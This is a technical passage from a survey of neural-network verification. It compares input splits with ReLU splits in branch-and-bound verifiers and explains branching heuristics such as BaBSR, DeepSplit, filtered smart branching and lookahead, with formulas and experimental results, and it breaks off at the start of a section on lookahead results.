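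## Controllers, image classifiers and correlated neurons: when each split wins

Verifiers commonly split inputs on small control networks and ReLUs on image classifiers. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), for example, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues split inputs for ACAS Xu and ReLUs for networks that classify digits and photographs. The usual reason is that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls intractable for images. But the number of phase combinations also grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and an image classifier can have more ReLUs than pixels.

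### The worst-case counts

Halving each of d inputs once gives 2^d boxes, while splitting on k unstable ReLUs gives at most 2^k leaves. The table compares ACAS Xu with a small classifier of handwritten MNIST digits from the 2020 experiments of Bunel and colleagues, assuming every ReLU is unstable.

| Network | Inputs | Boxes, 2^d | ReLUs | Leaves, 2^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 32 | 300 | about 10^90 |
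| MNIST, reduced network | 784 | about 10^236 | 1,226 | about 10^369 |

Going by these counts, input splits should win on both networks. On MNIST they do badly.

The two counts measure different amounts of progress. The 2^k leaves complete the proof, because an LP gives the exact answer once every ReLU has a fixed phase. Halving every input once gives 2^d boxes, which may still be too wide. With five inputs, halving each one ten times reduces ReluVal's error limit by a factor of about 1,000 but produces 2^50 (about 10^15) boxes.

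The count for ReLUs can also be far too high when the network has few inputs. Fifty neurons in the first hidden layer cut the input box along 50 planes. In five dimensions, these planes create at most 2,369,936 regions, so most of the 2^50 phase combinations never occur.

In practice, a verifier prunes most subproblems long before it reaches either limit, and the time it spends on each subproblem depends on how it computes bounds. Neither count alone is enough to predict the running time.

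### How much error one split removes

It is more useful to compare the effect of a single split. Take an unstable ReLU in the first hidden layer whose pre-activation ranges from −a to a, and suppose that all d inputs contribute equally to this range. The largest error of its triangle relaxation is −ul/(u − l) = a/2. Halving one input lowers u to a(1 − 1/d) in one half and raises l to −a(1 − 1/d) in the other. In both halves, the error falls by the fraction

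1/(2d − 1).

This fraction is 1/9 for five inputs and 1/1,567 for 784 inputs. A ReLU split removes the whole error of one neuron. If K such neurons contribute equally to the error in the output bound, one input split therefore removes as much error as K/(2d − 1) ReLU splits.

Each split also has a cost. If choosing an input split and recomputing the bounds takes c times as long as for a ReLU split, the input split is the better choice when

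K/(2d − 1) > c.

Here d should be the *effective input dimension*, which excludes inputs that are fixed or do not affect the output. A cut that stabilises several neurons removes all of their error in that half of the box, so the estimate on the left is too low. The estimate also ignores how a ReLU split affects other neurons through its sign constraint, so it can be wrong in favour of either split.

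### Controllers with a few inputs

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two splits within one program. Its task differs slightly from verification. Given a controller and one of its actions, the program uses linear bound propagation to compute polytopes that lie inside the set of inputs leading to that action. It splits the input region until the polytopes cover 75% of that set's volume.

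The three controllers balance a pole on a cart (Cartpole), land a spacecraft (Lunarlander) and steer an aircraft into formation (Dubinsrejoin). In each pair of results, the first number is for input splits and the second for ReLU splits.

| Controller | Inputs | ReLUs | Polytopes | Volume covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 128 | 3 / 106 | 78.0% / 75.3% | 4.2 s / 12.6 s |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 128 | 36 / 134 | 75.1% / 75.1% | 35.1 s / 14.2 s |
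| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 512 | 2 / 226 | 94.5% / 75.0% | 3.6 s / 34.9 s |

Input splits needed fewer polytopes than ReLU splits every time, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to cuts that stabilise several ReLUs at once. But on Lunarlander, input splits took more than twice as long. Choosing an input split involves trying every input and bounding both halves, whereas choosing a ReLU split only involves running sample points through the network and picking the neuron that divides the volume most evenly. As a result, input splitting took 0.97 seconds per polytope on Lunarlander, compared with 0.11 for ReLU splitting.

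The estimate from the previous section agrees with all three results if every ReLU counts as unstable.

| Controller | K/(2d − 1) | Cost ratio c | Predicted winner | Faster in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 18.3 | 11.9 | input splits | input splits |
| Lunarlander | 8.5 | 9.2 | ReLU splits | ReLU splits |
| Dubinsrejoin | 34.1 | 11.8 | input splits | input splits |

Three controllers are weak evidence, and Lunarlander is close to a tie. The compute ratios also come from the same runs that the estimate is meant to predict.

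The estimate wrongly predicts that input splits win easily on ACAS Xu, where K/(2d − 1) is 33 and a box takes only about 1.25 times as long as a ReLU subproblem when both methods use a naive rule. Bunel and colleagues found little difference between the methods, probably because LPs let each of reluBaB's splits tighten the bounds on many neurons.

Stability proofs give another reason to split the inputs. To show that a controller brings a system to rest, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the resting state that falls at every step. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) checks this condition with α,β-CROWN, which splits the box of possible states into smaller ones. The condition involves both the network and the physics of the system, which can include functions such as sines. Splitting a ReLU does not tighten the bounds on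 a sine, but a smaller box of states can tighten the bounds on every function in the condition.

The condition is hardest to prove near the resting state, where the decrease in the Lyapunov function approaches zero. The tool's developers therefore changed its branching heuristic to favour splits there. More recently, Kaulen and colleagues reported that clipping more than halved the running time of such proofs.

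*Closed-loop verification* follows a controller and the system it steers over many time steps. Each step adds another copy of the controller's neurons, while the box of initial states keeps the same dimension. A cut in the initial box can lose much of its effect after dozens of steps, even though the fixed dimension seems to favour input splits.

*Closing the Loop* presents CLIPPER, a verifier that can also split the range of a state variable at a later step. This split gives all the following steps a smaller box, as an input split would, and constrains a hidden value for the preceding steps, as a ReLU split would.

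The developers compared this method with splitting only the initial box, allowing 96 parts in each case. For a unicycle model, the final set of reachable states was 1.4 times smaller with this method, and the run time rose from 86 to 108 seconds. For an attitude controller, the set was 1.7 times smaller, and the time rose from 2,272 to 2,619 seconds. The comparison does not include ReLU splits.

### Image classifiers

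On the MNIST networks, Bunel and colleagues first tested each method on easy properties, which the MILP-based verifier MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds. BaBSB, the input-splitting method that did best on ACAS Xu, solved some of them but did much worse than MIPplanet. BaBSR, which splits ReLUs, did better than MIPplanet. In the full test, BaBSR did best overall on both the reduced network and a larger one with 4,804 ReLUs, although MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest properties of the reduced network.

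Splitting ReLUs was not enough on its own, since Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB all do it and none solved any easy property within 100 seconds. BaBSR differs from reluBaB in how it chooses which ReLU to split and in its intermediate bounds, which take much less computation.

BaBSB has a similar problem with computation time. With 784 pixels, choosing a cut takes 1,568 fast bounds instead of ten. Recomputing the intermediate bounds with two LPs for each ReLU in the reduced network would then take 2,452 LPs per subproblem, and the final LP alone takes 0.17 seconds.

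Each input cut also removes little error. In the first layer of the reduced network, each neuron takes input from only a 4 × 4 patch of pixels, so it has 16 effective inputs, and halving the range of one removes about 1/31 of the neuron's error. Each pixel feeds at most 16 of the layer's 784 neurons. Even if all 16 are unstable, one cut removes only about half as much first-layer error as one ReLU split.

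For the larger network, which has four times as many neurons in its first layer, the same calculation gives about two ReLU splits per input split. This would favour input splits if both kinds took the same amount of computation, but BaBSB's input splits take enough extra computation to reverse the advantage. BaBSR is also designed to choose a ReLU that matters more than average.

PREMAP has the same difficulty with many inputs. Zhang and colleagues report that trying splits on all 784 MNIST inputs can exceed GPU memory, so they split on ReLUs instead. ReLU splits worked much better with Lagrange multipliers like those in β-CROWN. When each pixel could change by up to 0.09, PREMAP covered 75.1% of the target region with 563 polytopes, compared with only 16.5% with 733 polytopes when it didn't use the multipliers.

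More inputs can also make ReLU splitting harder. In another set of 27 networks, Bunel and colleagues varied the number of inputs from 5 to 784, and almost all methods took longer as the number of inputs increased.

### Correlated neurons

TwinStream is a set of 81 small networks that Bunel and colleagues built to have highly correlated neurons in each layer. The networks have 5, 10 or 25 inputs and two to five layers of 5, 10 or 25 neurons. All the properties hold, so a verifier must prove every one. MIPplanet did best. BaB and BaBSB, which split on inputs, did worst, even though one might expect input splits to work well with so few inputs.

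A small example shows how this can happen. Let five inputs each range from −1 to 1, let z be their sum, and let two neurons both compute max(0, z). The output is

y = max(0, z) − max(0, z) + 1,

which is always 1. The triangle relaxation treats the two neurons separately, so at z = 0 it allows the first to be 0 while the second is 2.5. The lower bound on y is therefore −1.5.

Now halve every input at zero. If p of the five inputs are positive in a box, z ranges from −(5 − p) to p, and the lower bound on y is

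1 − p(5 − p)/5.

This is positive for p = 0, 1, 4 and 5, but equals −0.2 for p = 2 and 3, so 20 of the 32 boxes are still undecided. The boundary z = 0 runs diagonally through the input space, so cuts along the axes separate its two sides slowly.

ReLU splits cut directly along that boundary. Fixing both neurons produces four leaves, each of which gives the exact answer, so the proof takes seven subproblems. If the verifier also uses the sign constraint to recompute the second neuron's bounds, it needs only three, because fixing one neuron also fixes the other. Both counts stay the same when more inputs are added to the sum.

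Correlation also causes problems for methods that split ReLUs. BaBSR estimates the benefit of a split as if the other neurons stayed the same, which is a poor assumption when neurons are correlated. reluBaB uses the connection between neurons, but its LPs are slow. BaBSRL, a compromise that recomputes one layer with LPs after each split, did better than both.

### Large networks with few free inputs

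Some networks have thousands of neurons but few effective inputs. One way to verify a controller that takes camera images is to feed it from a *generator*, a network that turns a few numbers, such as position and angle, into an image. The combined model may have only five inputs, although the controller receives hundreds of pixels. The estimate then favours input splits, since K is large and 2d − 1 is only 9.

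But every cut changes the bounds throughout both networks, and updating them takes a lot of computation. The assumption of equal contributions is also less plausible here, because errors build up over many layers and one cut may barely tighten the bounds on neurons deep in the controller.

Fixing most of the pixels in an ordinary image classifier has a similar effect. In one PREMAP test, only a 4 × 4 patch of pixels at the centre of a digit could change, which leaves 16 effective inputs. The classifier has 600 ReLUs, so K/(2d − 1) could be as high as 19. Zhang and colleagues used ReLU splits, and their 678 polytopes covered only 42.7% of the target region. Input splits would be worth trying on such a query, since the program would have to compare 16 inputs instead of 784.

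### Tools that switch or combine

The simplest way to choose between input and ReLU splits automatically is to use a fixed threshold. Marabou, which builds on Reluplex, can divide a query among several processors. It first did this with input splits, and *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) added ReLU splits. By default, the version described in *Marabou 2.0* (2024) uses input splits to divide a query only when there are at most ten inputs.

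PyRAT bases the choice on network size instead and splits ReLUs only on larger networks. The two policies lead to the same split on ACAS Xu and MNIST but could lead to different ones on a generator with a controller, which has few inputs and many neurons. Users can also adjust PyRAT's settings. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), the tool can save its decisions as a tree and record where it spends its time.

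CORA chooses between the two kinds of split during the search. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) represents each set as a zonotope and expresses either split as a linear inequality on its coefficients. An input split restricts one of the original coefficients, and a ReLU split restricts a weighted sum of coefficients.

CORA compares the options using the gradient of the size of the output enclosure. The more common gradient of the network itself shows how strongly a neuron affects the output, but not whether splitting it would tighten the bound. CORA solved 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries. On a set of image classifiers, it solved 81.1% of the queries, while α,β-CROWN solved 87.8%. These results compare whole tools, so they don't show how much CORA gains from combining the splits.

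Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, give an explicit formula for the choice. Their networks use polynomials instead of ReLUs, and halving a neuron's range reduces its relaxation error to about a quarter. If the neuron contributes θ to the gap between the output bounds, splitting it therefore scores ¾θ. The score for halving input i is the sum over all neurons of

θ(1 − (1 − S/2)²),

where S is the share of the neuron's range that comes from input i. The program takes whichever split has the higher score.

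If all inputs have equal shares and all neurons are equally important, an input split wins when there are at least 4 neurons for five inputs, or at least 589 for 784 inputs. The formula doesn't need a separate threshold for the input dimension because the shares already reflect it.

CLIPPER also scores both kinds of split on one scale, using the gradient of the bound. All three methods estimate each split's effect from the current bounds, before computing how it will change the other neurons. Correlated neurons could therefore skew these estimates much as they skewed BaBSR's on TwinStream.

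## BaBSR: scoring every ReLU in one backward pass

A verifier that splits ReLUs must choose which one to split next at every node of the search tree. On the two MNIST networks of the previous section, it may have as many as 1,226 or 4,804 ReLUs to choose from. BaBSR, the ReLU-splitting verifier that Bunel and colleagues presented in 2020, ranks all of them with a single backward pass through the network. *Learning to Split* still listed BaBSR's rule among the standard heuristics in December 2025, although later rules that add trial splits have outperformed it.

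### Why a poor split is expensive

A split that hardly raises the lower bound produces two subproblems that are about as hard as their parent. If a proof requires splits on the same three ReLUs in every branch, the tree has 15 subproblems. If the verifier splits an irrelevant ReLU first, it must build this tree twice, which makes 31 subproblems. If every branch starts with five irrelevant splits, there are 32 copies of the tree and 511 subproblems. An irrelevant split near the bottom duplicates only the small subtree below it.

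Lu and Kumar (2019) warn in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* that on large networks, even slightly worse branching choices can increase the number of branches exponentially.

The most thorough rule is *strong branching*, which comes from integer programming. It computes the lower bound of both halves for every possible split and keeps the best split. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) calls this impractical for neural networks. On the larger MNIST network, where one LP takes more than two seconds, a single decision could take over five hours if every ReLU were unstable. Practical rules therefore estimate the effect of each split instead of computing it.

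### Rules that use little information

reluBaB's rule of taking the first unstable ReLU requires no computation, but the choice within a layer depends only on the order in which the neurons happen to be stored.

Reluplex's repair count contains a little more information. A ReLU needs repeated repairs when the linear constraints keep making its two variables violate the ReLU equation, so fixing its phase may well help. But the count depends on the path the simplex steps took, and it gives no guidance until Reluplex has made five repairs. Lu and Kumar class both Reluplex and Planet as random selection, which they say often ends in an exhaustive search because the best splits are rarely spread evenly over the network.

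The team behind ReluVal made an early attempt to measure a ReLU's importance in Neurify, a verifier described in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018). Neurify applies ReluVal's gradient calculation to hidden neurons instead of inputs, and first splits the unstable neuron whose pre-activation has the largest gradient.

They tested these splits on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, using 100 images. When each pixel could change by up to 5 grey levels, Neurify's relaxation alone left 58 images undecided, and adding ReLU splits reduced this to 12. With changes of up to 10 levels, the number fell only from 100 to 90, but with 25 levels it fell from 100 to 45. Splitting probably helped more at 25 levels than at 10 because counterexamples become common enough to find easily, which is how Wang and colleagues explain a similar pattern on other networks.

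On three smaller MNIST networks, Neurify also solved up to 65% more queries than a version of ReluVal that used the same relaxation but split the inputs. Both experiments show that splitting ReLUs helped, but they don't test the gradient rule itself, since no version split the ReLUs in a different order.

The gradient's main weakness is that it does not measure how much error a neuron's relaxation contributes. The largest possible error, −ul/(u − l), is about 0.01 for a neuron with l = −0.01 and u = 3, and 1 for a neuron with l = −2 and u = 2. If the first neuron has a gradient of 1.1 and the second a gradient of 1, Neurify splits the first, although its relaxation is already almost exact.

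### From the dual bound to a score

BaBSR's score combines the error with the neuron's influence on the output. Bunel and colleagues derived the score from the fast bound that BaBSB uses to compare input splits. Wong and Kolter introduced this bound in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) as a solution to the dual of the triangle LP.

The calculation uses four quantities for each unstable neuron:

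- b, the constant (or *bias*) that the network adds to the neuron's pre-activation
- s = u/(u − l), the slope of the two parallel lines around the ReLU
- E = −ul/(u − l), the vertical distance between these lines
- ν, the *backward coefficient*, which is how much the lower bound on the network's output falls when the neuron's output rises by 1.

In the last hidden layer, ν is the weight from the neuron to the network's output, with its sign reversed. For a neuron j in an earlier layer, the backward pass computes

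ν_j = Σ w_kj s_k ν_k,

where k runs over the neurons in the next layer and w_kj is the weight from j to k. The slope s_k is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Once the pass reaches the inputs, the lower bound is

b_out − Σ s_j ν_j b_j − Σ E_j max(0, ν_j) + min g·x.

Here b_out is the output bias, and g·x is the remaining linear function of the inputs, which the verifier minimises over the box. The first sum covers all hidden neurons and the second only the unstable ones. A neuron with a negative ν adds nothing to the second sum, because the pass replaces its ReLU with the lower line, which has no constant term.

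Suppose the verifier fixes the phase of one neuron. Its slope s becomes 0 if it is inactive and 1 if it is active, so the term sνb becomes 0 or νb, and its error term disappears either way. The new slope also changes the backward coefficients in all earlier layers, which in turn changes those layers' bias and error terms and the function g·x. The coefficients in the neuron's own layer and in later layers stay the same, because the pass computes them first.

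An exact calculation of these changes would need two more backward passes for each candidate, at least through the earlier layers. Bunel and colleagues avoid this by relying on an observation from their data sets. When the weights within each layer are of similar size, the changes to the neuron's own two terms usually dominate. If everything else stays fixed, the bound rises by

sνb + E max(0, ν)

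in the inactive half and by

(s − 1)νb + E max(0, ν)

in the active half. Like BaBSB, BaBSR looks at the worse half. It takes the smaller of these gains and then its absolute value:

score = |min(sνb, (s − 1)νb) + E max(0, ν)|.

This formula uses only the neuron's own quantities, which are all available after one backward pass for the parent subproblem, so that pass is enough to score every unstable ReLU. BaBSR then splits the ReLU with the highest score. By contrast, trying each split with the fast bound would take up to 2,452 passes on the smaller MNIST network.

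### The score on small examples

The table shows the estimated gains and the score for several combinations of limits, coefficient and bias.

| Limits | ν | b | Gain if inactive | Gain if active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −2 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
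| −1 and 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With no bias and a coefficient of 1, the score equals the error E. BaBSR would split the neuron with limits of −2 and 2, even though the other neuron has the same influence on the output and an equally wide range. If the chosen neuron had a bias of 1, its score would fall from 1 to 0.5 and BaBSR would split the other one instead.

With a coefficient of −1 and no bias, both scores are zero. Zero scores make sense for the triangle LP, which BaBSR uses for its final bounds. A negative ν means the network's output rises with the neuron's output h, so minimising the network's output pushes h down to max(0, z). The LP's solution then already satisfies this ReLU and remains feasible in one of the two halves. The bound in that half can rise only if the split also tightens the limits of other neurons.

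The last row shows how far the estimate can be from the true change, using the network y = max(0, x + 1) for x between −2 and 2. The fast bound replaces the ReLU with 0.75x + 0.75, which has a minimum of −0.75. In the inactive half, y is 0, so the bound rises by 0.75. The score's formula gives a fall of 0.75, because it includes the loss of the constant 0.75 but leaves out the change in the coefficient of x. The absolute value of this estimate happens to be correct. The omitted term is twice as large here as the one BaBSR keeps, so the observation about dominant terms is only a rule of thumb.

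Bunel and colleagues add two corrections for cases where they found the score unreliable. Splits in the sparsest convolutional layer, where each neuron depends on very few neurons in the previous layer, often barely improved the overall bound. BaBSR therefore splits on that layer only when the scores in all other layers are fairly small. In both MNIST networks, the sparsest layer is the first, which contains almost two-thirds of the ReLUs.

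The second correction applies when all scores are close to zero. Bunel and colleagues suggest switching to another rule, such as a random choice that favours the denser layers. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* describes a more informative fallback, which ranks neurons by E max(0, ν) alone. For example, a neuron with limits of −1 and 3, a coefficient of 1 and a bias of −1 has a score of 0 but a fallback score of 0.75.

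### The MNIST experiments

BaBSR also saves computation after choosing a split. In each half, it sets one of the split neuron's bounds to zero, updates the other intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic and the fast bound, and calls the LP solver only for the final lower bound.

Bunel and colleagues compared BaBSR with MIPplanet, which passes the MILP encoding to Gurobi, on 1,200 properties of the smaller network and 1,000 of the larger one, with a limit of one hour per property. Both methods used the same intermediate bounds, so the bounds cannot explain the difference in performance.

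| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 1,226 | 4,804 |
| Largest change per pixel (range 0 to 1) | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.175 |
| Easier properties | BaBSR clearly ahead | BaBSR clearly ahead |
| Hardest properties | MIPplanet slightly ahead | BaBSR clearly ahead |

BaBSR lost its lead only on the smaller network. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the score becomes less reliable deep in the search tree, where its rough estimates no longer reflect the effect of the remaining splits. An LP takes about 0.17 seconds on the smaller network, so about 20,000 can be solved in an hour. On the larger network, an LP takes more than five seconds by the paper's later figure, so at most about 700 can be solved in the same time. The search on the larger network may therefore end before it gets deep enough for the score to become unreliable.

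This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not test it directly. Gurobi also has its own branching rule and can derive further constraints during the search, which may help mainly on long runs. Either effect would let MIPplanet catch up on hard properties of a small network.

The score is also inaccurate for correlated neurons like those in TwinStream, because it is computed assuming that splitting one neuron leaves the others unchanged. Suppose ten neurons always have the same pre-activation and each has a score of 0.3, while an unrelated neuron has a score of 1. BaBSR splits the unrelated neuron. Fixing the phase of any one of the ten would also determine the phases of the other nine, and could remove a total error of 3 if the verifier updates their bounds.

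### DeepSplit: counting the effect on later neurons

Even without such strong correlations, a split can tighten the limits of neurons in later layers. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021), in *DEEPSPLIT*, designed a score that includes this benefit. They distinguish three effects of a ReLU split:

- The *direct effect* is that the neuron's own relaxation error disappears from the output bound.
- The *indirect effect* is that later neurons get tighter limits, and therefore tighter relaxations.
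- The *propagation effect* is that the neuron now passes on its exact linear function instead of the lower line of its relaxation.

Gradient scores such as Neurify's relate to the direct and propagation effects but leave out the indirect effect. BaBSR's formula also leaves it out. Its error term measures the direct effect, and its bias terms capture part of the propagation effect. DeepSplit instead sums the direct and indirect effects and omits the propagation effect, which had little influence in the DeepSplit paper's tests on ReLU networks.

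To estimate these effects, DeepSplit carries a linear function of the inputs forward through the network, along with a separate error term for each unstable ReLU. It can therefore look up how much of the error at any later neuron comes from a given earlier one. For a query in canonical form, a neuron's direct score is how much its error lowers the bound on the output.

Let e_jk be the error from neuron j when it reaches the pre-activation of a later neuron k, which has limits l_k and u_k. If e_jk is positive, it raises the upper limit, so splitting j should lower u_k by about e_jk. If u_k fell all the way to zero, k would become stable and its own error would vanish. DeepSplit therefore assumes that the split removes the fraction

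α_jk = e_jk/u_k

of k's error, or e_jk/l_k if e_jk is negative. The full score is

score(j) = direct(j) + Σ α_jk score(k),

where the sum covers the neurons in all later hidden layers. Neurons in the last hidden layer have only a direct score, so the calculation starts there and works backwards.

For example, in a small network, a neuron p with limits of −1 and 1 feeds neurons r and q in the next layer. Neuron r is always active and computes p + 1. Neuron q has limits of −2 and 2 and receives 2p plus some other inputs. The output is r − q. The relaxation error of p is 0.5. It contributes +0.5 to the output through r and −0.5 through q, whose relaxation has slope 0.5, so the contributions cancel.

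The direct score of p is therefore zero. Its BaBSR score is also zero because its backward coefficient is zero. But p adds an error of 1 to the pre-activation of q. This error is half of q's upper limit, and q has a direct score of 1, so p gets an indirect score of 0.5.

This overstates the benefit somewhat. Lowering q's upper limit from 2 to 1 reduces its error from 1 to 2/3, so the split removes a third of the error instead of half. However, only the order of the scores matters for choosing a split.

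DeepSplit can score input splits on the same scale as ReLU splits. An input has no relaxation error, so its score includes only indirect effects. For each neuron, α is half the share of the pre-activation's range that comes from that input. Below a chosen depth in the tree, DeepSplit considers only ReLUs, which ensures that the search can eventually fix every ReLU's phase.

Henriksen and Lomuscio switched off parts of their program one at a time on an MNIST network with two layers of 256 ReLUs.

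| Version | Queries solved | Time | Average branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 75 | 31.6 s | 8,643 |
| Direct score only | 75 | 429.9 s | 174,040 |
| Looser split constraints in the LP | 75 | 184.7 s | 82,966 |
| No backward bound propagation | 72 | 5,568.3 s | 1,470,569 |

Without the indirect score, the program needed about 20 times as many branches and took 13.6 times as long. In a network with two hidden layers, only inputs and first-layer ReLUs can have an indirect score, so the gain came from choosing these more often. BaBSR's special rule instead postpones splits in a sparse first layer. The two findings need not conflict, because this network is fully connected, whereas a first-layer neuron in a convolutional network connects to only a few neurons in the next layer.

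In this test, the quality of the bound mattered even more than the score. Without backward propagation, the program was 176 times slower and solved three fewer queries.

Henriksen and Lomuscio also compared DeepSplit with other tools that ran on CPUs. It was 90 times faster than their earlier verifier VeriNet, which already used a direct score, on fully connected networks and 12.3 times faster on convolutional ones. On the convolutional networks, the verifier ERAN proved 251 properties and DeepSplit proved 240, but ERAN was much slower and found only 3 counterexamples, compared with DeepSplit's 42. The comparison did not include BaBSR, so it does not show which of the two scores would work better in the same verifier.

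## Filtered smart branching, lookahead and learned rules

BaBSR and DeepSplit predict the effect of a split from numbers the verifier already has. Strong branching instead tests each unstable ReLU by splitting it, bounding both halves and then undoing the split. To reduce computation, later rules limit these trials to a few ReLUs or to the top of the search tree, or they use a model trained to predict the result.

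### Scoring a trial split

A trial produces two lower bounds, one for each half, and the verifier has to turn them into a single score. BaBSB, the input-splitting verifier, takes the worse half. Lu and Kumar average the two improvements instead. If l is the parent's negative lower bound and l1 and l2 are the bounds on the halves, their score is

m = (min(l1, 0) + min(l2, 0) − 2l)/(−2l).

It is 0 if neither bound improves and 1 if the verifier can prune both halves. The formula caps each bound at zero because a half with a positive bound needs no further improvement.

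The two scores can rank splits differently. Suppose the parent's bound is −2. Splitting ReLU p gives −1 in both halves, while splitting ReLU q gives −1.8 and 0.5. ReLU p has the better worse-half score, −1 against −1.8. ReLU q has the better average, 0.55 against 0.5, because the verifier can prune one half immediately. But q's other half is almost as hard as the parent, so the better choice depends on how much the next splits improve the bounds.

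### Filtered smart branching

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues made trial splits affordable in 2021 with *filtered smart branching*, which they describe in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. The rule has three steps:

1. Score every unstable ReLU with a variant of BaBSR's formula and with BaBSR's fallback score.
2. Shortlist the best ReLU in each layer under each score, which gives at most two candidates per layer.
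3. Try each candidate, bound both halves with the tighter of CROWN and the fast bound by Wong and Kolter, and keep the candidate with the best worse half.

The largest network in their main comparison has 6,756 ReLUs in five hidden layers. For a single branching decision on this network, strong branching could need 13,512 bounds, while filtered smart branching needs at most 20.

The variant in step 1 replaces a maximum in BaBSR's formula with a minimum. As printed, the new formula selects the larger of the two estimated gains, whereas BaBSR selects the smaller. De Palma and colleagues, however, say the change favours splits that help both halves. For the ReLU in the previous section, with estimated gains of 1.5 and 0.5, the score rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The difference matters less for a shortlist than for a final choice, because the trial in step 3 checks both halves.

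The experiments used the same CIFAR-10 networks, properties and time limit as the later tests of β-CROWN. Only the branching rule changed. Each entry gives the average time and average number of subproblems.

| Branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 823 s, 146,700 | 524 s, 67,496 | 234 s, 15,443 |
| Variant score, no trials | 704 s, 125,989 | 300 s, 38,477 | 256 s, 13,573 |
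| Graph network of Lu and Kumar | 634 s, 92,904 | 275 s, 25,337 | 88 s, 3,959 |
| Filtered smart branching | 546 s, 85,434 | 247 s, 20,324 | 32 s, 1,702 |

The variant score accounts for much of the gain on Wide. On Deep, it slightly increased the time because it led the verifier to branch on ReLUs in earlier layers, which meant updating more intermediate bounds. The gain on Deep came from the trials, which cut the number of subproblems to an eighth.

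In these runs the trials took a negligible share of the time, since each subproblem's final bound came from an iterative method that takes far longer than CROWN. β-CROWN computes its bounds faster, so trials take a larger share of its time, but the trials still sped up β-CROWN on all three networks.

### Pseudo-impact: trials the solver runs anyway

In some verifiers, the search for a counterexample already tests the effect of changing a ReLU's phase. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, added such a search to Marabou under the name DeepSoI. It starts from an LP solution under the triangle relaxation, which gives each ReLU a pre-activation z and an output h that may not match. The error of a ReLU is

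min(h − z, h),

where h − z is the error if the neuron is active and h is the error if it is inactive. The *sum of infeasibilities* adds up these errors. If the total is zero, every ReLU is consistent and the solution is a real counterexample.

An LP solver cannot minimise this sum directly because of the minimum inside each term. DeepSoI therefore guesses a phase for every ReLU, which makes the sum linear, and solves the resulting LP. Then it flips the phase of a random ReLU and solves again. It accepts every flip that lowers the result and some that raise it, and stops after two rejections.

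Each flip shows how much one ReLU affects the total error. The *pseudo-impact* of a ReLU is a running average of these changes:

new value = ½ · old value + ½ · |change in the minimum|.

When the search fails to find a counterexample, Marabou splits the ReLU with the highest score. A ReLU's score might start at 0, rise to 0.4 after a change of 0.8, and fall to 0.3 after a change of 0.2. Near the root, Marabou uses a fixed order instead because it has recorded too few flips.

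On 990 queries with a one-hour limit, Marabou with DeepSoI solved 730 using pseudo-impact and 711 using an older rule that estimates how many bounds a split would tighten. On one network, the older rule solved five more queries than pseudo-impact. Running both rules in parallel solved 742. DeepSoI made a far larger difference than the choice of rule, since Marabou without it solved only 463 queries using the older rule.

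### Lookahead: trying two levels

Filtered smart branching tries one split at a time, so it cannot detect a split that pays off only after the next one. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try two levels. They implemented the method in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN:

1. Preselect candidates. Marabou takes the ten ReLUs with the most undecided phases, judged by how their limits lie around zero. α,β-CROWN takes the 15 with the highest BaBSR scores.
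2. Simulate a split on each candidate and propagate the bounds in both halves. In each half, pick a second ReLU with the verifier's usual rule and split that too. This gives four leaves per candidate.
3. Score the results. Marabou counts the ReLUs that have become stable, and α,β-CROWN measures how far the bounds have tightened.
4. Combine the scores of each pair of branches, working up from the leaves to the candidate.
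5. Restore the original state and split on the candidate with the best score.

Each candidate requires six rounds of bound propagation, two at the first level and four at the second. One decision therefore takes 60 rounds in Marabou and 90 in α,β-CROWN. To limit this computation, Marabou uses lookahead only in the top five levels of the tree, and α,β-CROWN uses it only in its first five rounds of branching. Each then returns to its usual rule.

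For step 4, Marabou uses a balance score. If one branch stabilises a ReLUs and the other stabilises b, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

An outcome of 9 and 1 scores 9/11, or about 0.8, while 5 and 5 scores 25/11, or about 2.3. The score never exceeds the smaller of the two numbers, so a very good branch cannot make up for a poor one. For example, an outcome of 100 and 2 scores only about 1.9.

The worst-case size of the tree explains this preference. With 20 unstable ReLUs left after the split, stabilising five in each branch leaves at most 2 · 2^15 = 65,536 phase combinations. Stabilising nine in one branch and one in the other leaves at most 2^11 + 2^19 = 526,336, about eight times as many, and almost all of them are in the branch where only one ReLU was stabilised.

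α,β-CROWN combines its scores in the same way, but halves the result and adds it to the immediate score of the first split. Filtered smart branching is a special case of lookahead with one level, applied at every node.

### What lookahead gained

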